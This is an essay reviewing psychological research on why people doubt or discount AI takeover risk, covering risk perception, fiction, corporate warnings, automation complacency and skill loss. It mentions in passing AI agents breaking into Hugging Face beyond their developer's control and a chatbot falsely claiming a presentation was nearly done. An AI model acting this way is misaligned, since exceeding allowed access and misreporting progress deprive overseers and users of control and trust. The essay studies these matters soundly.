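People may notice a slow change more if they see it as a series of events. In experiments published in 2025 as *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 people about a fictional town where residents skated on a lake in winter. Some participants saw a graph of average winter temperatures over eighty years, and others saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers paired the graphs so that both showed equally strong trends.

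People who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 10, against 6.6 for those who saw the temperatures. They also thought the temperature had changed more, even though the other group had seen the temperatures themselves. The result was similar with data from five real lakes, where the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7. Both experiments replicated successfully, though Liu and colleagues ran the replications themselves.

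A further experiment, with 398 people, helps explain the difference. Seventy-three per cent of those who saw the lake data thought the pattern had suddenly changed at some point, compared with 56% of those who saw the temperatures. Neither kind of graph contained a sudden change, because the researchers had generated the data with a steady trend. People who thought they saw one tended to rate the impact of climate change higher.

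These experiments don't always fit well with the story of the frog that fails to notice the water getting hotter. Gradual change made a weaker impression than yes-or-no events, but a rating of 6.6 out of 10 isn't apathy. In another of the team's experiments, people who saw the temperature graph thought climate change had a greater impact than people who saw no data did.

None of the experiments was about AI, but one that was would be easy to design. Participants could read about a bank where the share of loan refusals that a human reads falls from 100% to 4% over fifteen years. One group could see that percentage for each year. Another could see whether, in each year, a customer with a good case had managed to get a human to reverse a refusal. If the second group were more worried, that would suggest that gradual disempowerment seems unconvincing partly because it produces so few events.

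### Agreeing without feeling it

In *Alief and Belief* (2008), the philosopher Tamar Gendler discusses visitors to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon. They believe the walkway is safe, or they wouldn't step onto it, but many of them tremble. Gendler attributes the trembling to an alief, an automatic response that combines an impression (a long way down), a feeling (fear) and an urge to act (get off). Aliefs come from habit and association, and they often stay the same when new evidence leads people to revise their beliefs.

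One of Gendler's examples is a 1986 experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues. Participants watched someone pour sugar from a commercial packet into two bottles. The participants themselves then labeled one bottle sugar and the other sodium cyanide, a poison. They were less willing to drink sugar water from the bottle labeled as poison, though they knew both bottles held sugar. Rozin's group later found some of the same reluctance when the label said the contents were *not* sodium cyanide.

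In both of these examples, people feel afraid of something they believe is safe. A person who accepts that AI could take control but feels no alarm would be doing the opposite, believing in a danger without feeling afraid. Similarly, most drivers know that driving is one of the more dangerous things they do, yet they feel calm at seventy miles an hour because thousands of journeys have ended safely. People have also had thousands of uneventful days with computers, which may keep them calm about AI in the same way.

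*Beware your emotional firewall*, a personal essay from 2025, describes understanding that certain drastic political events in the United States were possible, but being unable to feel it until they happened. This is one person's account, so it can't show how common the experience is. The essay argues that people put claims through a gut check, and that extreme outcomes from AI probably fail almost everyone's. It also concedes that the gut check usually serves people well, because it keeps most conspiracy theories at the fringe.

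Some philosophers doubt that aliefs exist. Gregory Currie and Anna Ichino, and separately Eric Mandelbaum, have argued that more familiar mental states can explain Gendler's examples. The dispute affects how we interpret the many voters who say AI is likely to cause extinction but rank it low among political issues. On Gendler's account, they could sincerely believe it while still reacting out of habit as if everything were fine. If the critics are right, a simpler possibility is that they don't believe it very firmly.

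Research on psychological distance offers a different explanation. According to Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal level theory, people think more abstractly about things that are far away in time or space, that happen to people unlike them, or that may never happen. In one early experiment, people who imagined doing an activity next year tended to describe its purpose, while those who imagined doing it tomorrow tended to describe the steps. An AI takeover seems distant in at least two of these ways, because it lies in the future and may never happen, so people might discuss it calmly as an idea without considering what it would do to them.

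The evidence for the theory is weaker than it once looked. In 2022 Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the published experiments, allowing for journals' tendency to print positive results, and concluded that the literature had substantially overestimated the effects. Psychologists have applied the theory to climate change more than to any other danger, but a 2023 review by Anne van Valkengoed and colleagues found that most people already see climate change as happening now and close to home. Distance is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for people's doubts about the danger from AI.

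Familiarity could also dull people's feelings. In the mere-exposure effect, people come to like things more just by encountering them repeatedly. Robert Bornstein's 1989 analysis of 208 experiments found the effect robust. It might lead engineers who work with an AI system every day to feel that it is safe, especially if they share the common tendency to think that bad things happen mostly to other people. But in YouGov's 2023 survey, frequent users of AI were more worried about extinction than people who never used it, although age may explain the gap.

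### How bad extinction seems

A person might also fail to take the danger seriously because extinction doesn't strike them as very different from other catastrophes. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), using samples of the British and American public and British students, 2,507 people in all. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants considered three outcomes:

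- there is no catastrophe
- a catastrophe kills 80% of the world's population
- a catastrophe kills everyone

Nearly everybody agrees that a catastrophe that kills 80% of people is worse than no catastrophe, and that one that kills everyone is worse still. One study tested which of these two differences people thought was bigger. The first involves four times as many deaths as the second, but the second also prevents every future generation from existing. Parfit, who used 99% instead of 80%, thought the second difference was much greater.

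Most participants disagreed with him. Only about 23% thought the difference between 80% and everyone dying was larger. A large majority thought humanity should prevent extinction, but most didn't see it as uniquely bad.

Participants' answers changed with the scenario. When the victims were zebras instead of humans, about 44% thought extinction was uniquely bad. When the catastrophe sterilised people without killing them, about 47% did. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people usually focus on the immediate deaths more than on the loss of the future. When participants were told that humanity would otherwise have a very long future, better than the present in every way, about 77% considered extinction uniquely bad.

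Somebody who cares mainly about people alive today, or who expects the future to be grim, has a consistent reason to think that the first step is bigger, so it would be unfair to call the 23% figure a simple error. The change from 23% to 77% suggests that many people hadn't thought about the future until the researchers brought it up, but it also came from telling them that the future would be wonderful.

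The study was about how bad extinction would be, not how likely it is, and its scenarios didn't involve AI. It therefore helps explain why people who believe in the danger may not give it priority, but does little to explain why others don't believe in it. It also doesn't directly apply to a takeover that people survive. If people focus on deaths, they may be even less troubled by what Bales calls disenfranchisement, in which everyone could live comfortably and humanity would merely lose its say.

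People's feelings respond poorly to large numbers, a tendency psychologists call scope insensitivity. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. On average, they offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Someone who responded to human lives in the same way would feel too little about a danger to eight billion people, though they might also feel too much about a danger to fifty.

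### When the same habits exaggerate a danger

The same biases that make people too calm about AI can also make them too frightened. Tversky and Kahneman remark that many people must have felt an accidental nuclear war was more likely just after watching a film about one, though they appeal to readers' experience and give no data. They also suggest that people dwell on extreme outcomes, such as winning a lottery or dying in a plane crash, and so come to think them more likely than they are. Extinction is about as extreme as an outcome can be. A researcher who has spent years imagining how AI might cause it will easily think of such scenarios, and may mistake that ease for evidence that they are likely.

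Detailed stories are especially persuasive. The essay about the emotional firewall recommends *AI 2027*, a scenario that follows the development of dangerous AI step by step, because its writers are trying to get past readers' gut reactions. The essay admits that this exact scenario "will not happen". Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but, like each of Winfield's ifs, less likely to come true. Tversky and Kahneman add that once people have a compelling scenario in mind, they find it harder to think of others, including ones that end differently.

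Yes-or-no events can also mislead people by making gradual change look sudden. The people who saw Townsville's lake data were more worried partly because they saw a sudden change that wasn't there. News about AI often reports similar events, such as a system passing an examination or beating a champion that no system had beaten before. Steady improvement in the underlying technology could therefore look like a series of leaps.

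An unprecedented danger can still seem real if people have imagined it often enough. There has never been an alien invasion, but the Americans who told YouGov they were concerned about one had probably seen several in films.

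## How do science fiction, distrust and self-interest affect what people believe about AI?

The word "robot" comes from a play about a robot rebellion, Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920), and writers have retold the story many times since. These stories might make people more afraid of AI by helping them picture a takeover, but they might also make a takeover seem like something that only happens in films.

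Many of the best-known warnings about AI come from companies that sell it, which makes some listeners suspicious. When people decide what to think or say about AI, they may also consider how their views could affect their salary, reputation and friendships.

### Berent's explanation of the fear

The psychologist Iris Berent argues in the Los Angeles Times article *The real reason we're afraid of robots* that stories about creations that rebel are popular because of how the human mind works. People told such stories long before anyone built a computer, including those of Frankenstein's monster and the golem, a clay figure brought to life by magic in Jewish legend.

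Berent's explanation starts with how people understand movement. We would be astonished if a ball started rolling by itself, but not if a person got up from the sofa. We expect objects to move only when something pushes them, and people to move because of what they think and want. Berent says that we also intuitively feel that thinking is separate from matter, even if we know that brains do it. A thinking machine conflicts with this feeling. People imagine an immaterial mind inside the machine, with a will of its own, rather than accept that silicon can think. This mixture of mind and matter frightens them, and they mistake their own fear for a sign that the machine is hostile.

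The first part of this argument has some experimental support. Northeastern University's *Research shows idea that mind and body are separate is natural* (2022) describes a study by Berent and Rachel Theodore, which found that neurotypical people naturally see mind and body as separate, while autistic people are more likely to see them as one. If Berent is also right about robots, autistic people should tend to find the idea of an AI takeover less frightening. Researchers could check this, but her article reports no test of the link between these intuitions and fear of AI.

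Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, come closer to testing it. In four experiments with 2,702 people, they described an AI as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. Calling the AI sentient did more to make people see a mind in it, but calling it autonomous did more to make them feel threatened by AI. If people feared AI because they saw a mind in it, sentience should have frightened them more. Berent could reply that she was writing about agency as well as feelings, and that autonomy is close to agency. But people can be wary of a machine that acts by itself without having a mistaken intuition about matter, because such a machine is obviously harder to control.

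Fear may also lead people to see AI as more human, rather than seeing it as human making them afraid. After Hou and colleagues gave people articles warning of catastrophe, the readers used more human-like language to describe a conversation with a chatbot. But human-like language in neutral articles hardly changed anyone's views.

Berent admits that her theory doesn't prove a robot rebellion impossible. She argues that none is in sight by citing the weaknesses of AI at the time, such as Siri listing McDonald's restaurants when asked for restaurants that were not McDonald's. That argument looks very dated now that AI agents have broken into Hugging Face.

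Her theory also doesn't explain why so many people find a takeover ridiculous. The intuition she describes could produce doubt, because someone who feels that matter can't think may conclude that a computer only imitates thought and so could never really plan to take control.

### Does fiction make the danger seem unreal?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that films make an AI takeover seem to belong with superhero villains. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, adds in its essay *The difficult psychology of existential risk* that fiction has taught people to expect a happy ending, in which the AI makes a foolish mistake and the hero outwits it. These are campaigners' observations, and neither group tested them.

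Some people use science fiction to dismiss warnings about AI. ITIF (2016), a technology policy think tank in Washington, described the fear that humans could lose control of AI as "paranoia about evil machines" and told policymakers not to rely on science fiction films to understand technology.

Whether something has appeared in a story is a poor guide to whether it will happen. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, three decades before anyone built one, but he also described a Martian invasion, which hasn't happened. The fact that robot uprisings are familiar from fiction is therefore a bad reason either to dismiss them or to expect them. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* says that superintelligence is easy to talk about because it makes for wonderful stories, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

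Two political scientists, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, tested whether fiction affects views about autonomous weapons, and described the experiment in Good Authority, a website about political science. They asked 1,000 Americans about the weapons and about which popular films and programmes they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half the participants answered the questions about films first, so that they would have science fiction in mind. This made no significant difference across the whole sample, and neither did calling the weapons "killer robots". But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and answering the film questions first made them more opposed still.

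So the films didn't seem to frighten the public in general, and they didn't make people dismiss the weapons either. But autonomous weapons are a much less exotic idea than an AI takeover, and people may find them harder to dismiss.

Fiction can influence people even when they know it is made up. *It’s the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence. The stories did not reduce their trust in politics, although many had assumed they would.

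Evidence on how science fiction influences views about AI is mixed. In a 2020 survey by the University of Delaware, 67% of Americans who often watched science fiction wanted more effort to develop AI, compared with 55% of those who didn't watch it. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes*, a preliminary study, likewise found that people who had seen more robot films felt more positive about robots. But in *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy*, Bo, Marof and Zaremohzzabieh reviewed nine studies and concluded that dark portrayals significantly increase fear of AI.

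Both findings could be true. People who like technology probably choose to watch more science fiction, which would make viewers look enthusiastic even if the films worried them a little. The tone of the story may matter too. *Optimus Primed* (Banks, 2020) asked 410 Americans to name robot characters and to explain what real robots are and how they work. The characters they remembered had little connection with their explanations. But people who sympathised with the characters tended to judge a real robot in a video more kindly.

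These studies mostly measured whether people liked or feared the technology. A person can fear robots and still think a robot uprising is impossible, so the studies provide little evidence about whether fiction makes people dismiss a takeover.

### When a warning sounds like an advertisement

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Companies don't usually warn that their own products might cause human extinction, so people could reasonably wonder what these companies stood to gain.

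The warning may have been a kind of advertising. A system that could overpower humanity would have to be extremely capable, and investors and customers pay for capability. The companies may also have wanted rules that would hurt their competitors. If a law required every AI developer to run safety tests costing $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend a thousandth of it on the tests, but a start-up with $10 million in revenue would have to spend all of it.

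*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, questions whether talk of existential risk caused the boom in investment. It suggests the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted investors, and people then became more worried because AI was developing faster. It takes more seriously the complaint that technology executives resist regulation while recommending self-regulation. PauseAI, which has its own cause to promote, points out that the companies said almost nothing about these risks until May 2023, and that many of the scientists who warn about them have nothing to gain.

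A warning deserves less weight if the speaker would be likely to give it even when there was no danger. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. She thinks a company would have an 80% chance of issuing a warning if the danger were real, and a 60% chance if it weren't, because warnings attract investors. The company's warning should raise her estimate only to about 13%. Suppose instead that the warning came from a retired scientist with nothing to sell, who would have a 50% chance of speaking out if the danger were real and a 5% chance if it weren't. That warning should raise her estimate from 10% to about 53%.

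So she would be right to give the company's warning little weight, but wrong to treat it as evidence that AI is safe. The warning would lower her estimate of the danger only if companies were more likely to warn of a false danger than a real one. She should also be suspicious of companies' reassurances, since an executive has an even more obvious reason to say that a product is safe.

A warning deserves more weight if it goes against the speaker's interests. An engineer who resigns to speak freely gives up a salary, and a company that supports a strict rule may delay its own next model. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in is harder to judge, because it showed how capable the company's agents were but also drew attention to the company's failure to control them.

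In a five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, 42% of people thought that AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. This distrust doesn't have to make people doubt the danger, because somebody who thinks the companies are greedy and careless has a good reason to expect them to lose control of what they build. People on lower incomes in the same survey were more worried about AI's harmful effects, and Trippenbach and colleagues connect this worry with a wider distrust of institutions among poorer people.

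### Motivated reasoning and staying quiet

In motivated reasoning, people judge evidence partly by whether they like the conclusion it supports. They accept a weak argument for a conclusion they want and look hard for flaws in a strong argument against it. This isn't the same as lying, because they usually don't notice they are doing it. An engineer who is counting on her AI company's shares to pay for her house may sincerely find the arguments that AI is dangerous unconvincing.

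Bengio, one of the scientists who now warn about AI, has said that something like this happened to him. PauseAI quotes him as saying that people want to feel good about their work, so pride makes it hard to admit that what they spent decades building might be dangerous. His account is useful because he is describing his own mistake, but he gave it after changing his mind, and one person's memory isn't evidence of how common the problem is.

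Field explains researchers' doubts differently, arguing that many of them don't know much about AI safety. Both explanations could be true, because people may avoid reading about a subject that threatens their work. A motive for believing something also doesn't show that the belief is wrong. The engineer's shares give her a reason to want AI to be safe, but her arguments could still be good, and the only way to find out is to examine them.

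People who warn about AI have motives as well. Some have written books, raised money or built careers on the danger, and would be embarrassed to learn that it was small. They may also enjoy feeling that they understand something important before everyone else.

People who privately believe in the danger may keep quiet for fear of being laughed at. PauseAI says that people laughed when someone first raised the subject at the White House, and that politicians and professionals fear for their reputations. It quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune as saying that it was once almost dangerous for a career to admit being worried. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Washington Post* article in which critics said that the warnings "sound closer to a religion than research".

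Silence about the dangers of AI can sustain itself. In a meeting of ten people, six might privately worry about AI while each thinks nobody else does. All six keep quiet to avoid looking foolish, and each takes the others' silence as proof that they aren't worried. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. An outsider would think everybody there found the danger absurd.

The evidence that this happens with AI consists mostly of anecdotes like these. Many people admit to concern when a pollster asks, so casual conversation may be a poor guide to what people think. But to show pluralistic ignorance, a pollster would also have to ask people how worried they thought others were, and find that they guessed too low. Fear of ridicule has probably weakened since the heads of large companies began giving the same warnings. Social pressure can also discourage scepticism, and a researcher at an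 AI safety organisation might find it awkward to say that the danger is exaggerated.

### Do warnings distract people from present harms?

Berent worries that people who concentrate on unlikely scenarios will ignore more pressing problems with AI. The journal *Nature* made a similar complaint in a 2023 editorial. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this idea in three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them from Britain and the rest from the United States.

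Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated various outcomes of AI.

The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi realised that their question mixed up whether AI could cause a disaster with whether it would, so they added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

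The researchers found no consistent sign that headlines about existential risk distracted people from AI's immediate harms. In the first experiment, the headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harms. In the second, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily have been chance.

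After reading about extinction, participants still thought immediate harms such as misinformation and job losses were more likely than existential ones. Warnings can evidently make people take a catastrophe a little more seriously without convincing them it is probable.

The experiments measured what individuals thought just after reading a few headlines. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, they don't show whether talk of existential risk affects funding, regulation and which experts get a hearing. Research money spent on one danger can't be spent on another, even though a reader can worry about both.

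### What happened at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) examined a longer form of persuasion than headlines. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about the danger of AI. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

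About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match before-and-after surveys for 89 of them. These 89 people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (54) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and six lowered it.

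| How much they had heard about the danger before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their minds most, perhaps because the arguments were new to them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate. Two lowered it, but that is too few to show a trend.

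Before the event, people who knew more about the subject gave estimates similar to those of people who knew less. In Field's survey, by contrast, researchers who knew more about AI safety tended to be more worried. But the audience was probably not representative, because they had chosen to attend an evening event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their mean estimate was already about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers had given in 2023.

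The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same questions twice. Some people may have given higher answers because they knew what the speaker hoped to hear, although the survey was anonymous. Forty people completed only the first survey, and those who left or lost interest may have been the least persuaded. The two researchers were also the speaker and the moderator. Soares was the only speaker, and a good talk by a sceptic might have moved the newcomers just as far in the opposite direction.

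### Making the danger personal

If people doubt the danger because it seems remote, a more personal story might work better than an argument. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (*The As-If Machine*, 2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives after an imagined event. They tested it with stories about cuts to science funding (1,007 people) and a cyberattack on satellites (894 people), neither related to AI takeover. In the first test, participants spent about six minutes writing about having to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist.

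Writing these stories made both problems feel closer than reading an expert's story did, by a little over a third of a standard deviation. As at Harvard, newcomers tended to change most. But feeling closer to a problem didn't always change what people wanted done about it. Compared with reading the expert's story, writing one raised support for satellite security by 0.54 standard deviations, but support for science funding by only 0.16. Compared with writing about something unrelated, the effect on support for science funding was too small to distinguish from chance.

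Trippenbach and colleagues also think personal stakes matter. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans short messages about AI, four at a time, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. They wanted to find out what might persuade people to sign a petition or contact a politician. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst.

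Part of their explanation is that reminders of death make people defensive. That doesn't fit the results very well, because messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, and people in focus groups who discussed children often mentioned teenagers who had killed themselves. A simpler explanation is that people found jobs and children easier to relate to. The test measured which messages people found compelling, not which ones they believed.

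All of these methods also work for imaginary dangers. Ashkinaze and colleagues show how researchers can set up the As-If Machine for a new subject by giving the settings for a story in which gravity stops working.

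## Does relying on computers make people feel more in control than they are?

Most people already use computers all day. YouGov found that many are uneasy about this, yet people keep relying on computers more, which suggests that relying on a machine doesn't feel like giving something up.

Relying on computers often makes people feel more in control. A tenant who asks a chatbot to explain her lease can argue with her landlord for the first time, and she feels more in control of her life. She may well be, by Chin and colleagues' definition of control as being able to set goals and reliably achieve them. But her feeling is based on how things have gone so far. Whether she can reliably get what she wants also depends on what would happen if the explanation were wrong, or if she had to manage without the chatbot.

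### What daily users think they gain

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore who used a chatbot every day. Between April and July 2025, they recorded short videos about three of their experiences with AI. The researchers then interviewed each of them for about two hours at home or at work, sometimes with a friend or relative who could offer a different view.

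In the study, the researchers defined agency as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world, and looked for signs of it in what participants told them, without using a test or rating scale. Most often, participants felt that AI had made them more capable. One man photographed a broken door and learned the name of the part he needed. A father in Singapore read up on autism services for his son, and felt he could now judge whether the clinicians knew their job.

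Serious errors didn't put people off. A business owner whom the researchers call Rhonda asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it. She believed AI had helped her escape a religious cult and raised her from 60% of her potential to over 80%. Sal, a medical student, found that a chatbot had invented a key figure in its investment advice. He laughed it off, saying he had never trusted the chatbot.

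Some of these gains are real. The door, for example, presumably shut properly afterwards. Others are hard to verify. A woman who credits AI with her higher pay might have got the rise anyway, and the study had no comparison group. The study also recruited only daily users, so it would have missed anyone who had given up on chatbots after a bad error. Google, which makes a chatbot, funded the research, though Beacock and colleagues say that some of the gains may be illusory.

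These people had doubts about AI. Travis, who used it to analyse data, caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself he was "getting dumb". Most participants were very sceptical about AI's effects on society, and few felt they had any more influence over government or the labour market. They kept using it anyway, which is understandable, because one person who gave up chatbots would lose the help without changing where society was heading.

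An older series of experiments tested more directly whether people mistake a computer's knowledge for their own. In 2015 the psychologists Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil had some participants search the internet for explanations of everyday things, such as how a zip works. Afterwards these people rated their own ability to explain unrelated subjects more highly than people who hadn't searched rated theirs.

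### Why people check less

Automation complacency can make an improved machine more dangerous than the one it replaced. Suppose software prepares 1,000 prescriptions a day and gets ten wrong. A pharmacist checks them all and catches nine of the errors, so one reaches a patient. The software is then improved and makes only two errors a day. After weeks of finding almost nothing, the pharmacist checks only one prescription in four and spends the time saved on other work. She now catches fewer than a quarter of the errors, so about 1.5 a day reach patients, more than before the improvement. If she had kept checking every prescription, about one error would have reached a patient every five days.

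To her, things seem to have improved enormously. She used to find nine errors a day and now finds about one every two days. She learns of the errors she misses only if a patient falls ill and someone traces the cause.

Calling her lazy would be harsh, because checking 1,000 prescriptions to find two errors takes hours that she could spend with patients, and people can't check everything. Complacency means checking less than the stakes justify, and it's much easier to judge how much checking was justified after an accident than before.

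In a 2010 review of decades of research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency about automation arises mainly when other tasks compete for people's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system watched the engine. The volunteers noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) ranks reduced vigilance among the best-documented findings about people and automation.

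### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. Its autopilot used GPS positions to correct for wind and current. About 52 minutes into the voyage, the cable from the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver then estimated the ship's position from its course and speed alone, a method called dead reckoning that ignores drift. The autopilot's designers had not programmed it to detect the change. For more than 33 hours, wind and sea pushed the ship slowly west while the display showed it almost exactly on course.

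The officers kept checking the ship's position. NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the report of the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes them marking it on a chart every hour, but they took each position from the GPS. The ship also carried Loran-C, a separate navigation system that used radio stations on land. The officers regarded it as a backup in case the GPS failed, and didn't know that the GPS already had. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems twice on the second afternoon and found them about a mile apart, which seems inconsistent with how far the ship must have drifted by then.

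That evening, he saw an object on the radar just where and when he expected the buoy that marked the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. The setting sun dazzled him, so he couldn't confirm it by eye. The object was probably a different buoy, marking a shoal about 17 miles to the west.

The second officer took over at 8 p.m. His lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and later blue and white water ahead, a sign of shallows. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He also did not see the next buoy, but told the captain that he had. At about 10.25 p.m. the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the accident cost about $7 million in damage and lost revenue.

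The captain had asked about the first buoy three times and repeatedly visited the bridge to check the chart and the radar display, but both depended on the same GPS signal. With an autopilot, hourly positions and a conscientious captain, the crew had good reason to feel that they were keeping a careful watch, even though a loose cable had made the position information they all relied on wrong.

The investigators named the officers' overreliance on automation as a cause, along with poor training and poor design. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise line points out that the shipowner hadn't bought the training that the autopilot's manufacturer offered. Complacency could explain why the second officer failed to check for a buoy, but it doesn't fully explain why he said he had seen it when he hadn't. Perhaps he was so sure of the display that he thought the buoy must be there.

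### Can people tell when an AI is wrong?

The officers could have looked out of the window, but someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may have no such obvious way to check the answer. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a 2024 study which found that imperfect fact-checks from a language model could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

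People need some knowledge of their own to spot an AI's mistakes, and using AI may keep them from gaining it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that used an unfamiliar code library, a collection of ready-made software. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant able to write the entire solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, that tested whether they could understand the library's concepts, read code that used it and find errors.

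The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% and 67%, a slightly larger gap. The groups differed most on finding errors, the skill people most need to supervise an AI's work. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes on their questions to the assistant.

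Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time, minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find errors or check their work | 4 | 31 | 24% |
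| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People who had the AI do the checking scored lowest. They were also the slowest, so they may have been struggling from the start. The groups are tiny and people chose how to use the assistant, so the table suggests what helps people learn but doesn't prove it.

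Participants in the AI group accurately reported learning less than the others did. But knowing this may not be enough to change people's habits. In an early trial of the experiment, 35% of those told to work without AI used it anyway. When the researchers made the rule more explicit, about 25% still did.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite overall. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test they took without it straight afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. About 70% of those with access used AI, most of them mainly as a tutor. Those who had it write for them handed in better essays, but had no such advantage when they wrote another essay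 without help a week later.

The instructions may explain some of the difference between these two experiments. Shen and Tamkin paid everyone the same fee and told them to finish as fast as possible, while Contractor and Reyes gave students a fixed amount of time and paid them partly by results. Workers might therefore learn more from AI when their employer rewards understanding rather than speed.

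Other experiments suggest that people do worse when they use AI mainly to get answers. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fractions, and those who had been able to ask an AI for solutions did worse and gave up more readily when they later worked alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 people in which the harm was greatest for those who asked for solutions instead of hints.

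These studies are mostly about people failing to learn something in the first place, over an hour or so. They also show how misleading a person's performance with AI can be. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who solved logic puzzles with AI seemed more skilled than they later proved to be without it. A teacher can misjudge a whole class in the same way. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), after the release of ChatGPT, students' retention of mathematics that AI can easily do fell on supervised tests, compared with mathematics that is harder for AI. On unsupervised tests it seemed to rise, with the odds of a correct answer up by 85%. A school that looked only at the unsupervised results would conclude that its students were learning more.

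### Do experts lose skills they already have?

Scientific American reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried that relying too much on AI would make them lose their skills.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined records from four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

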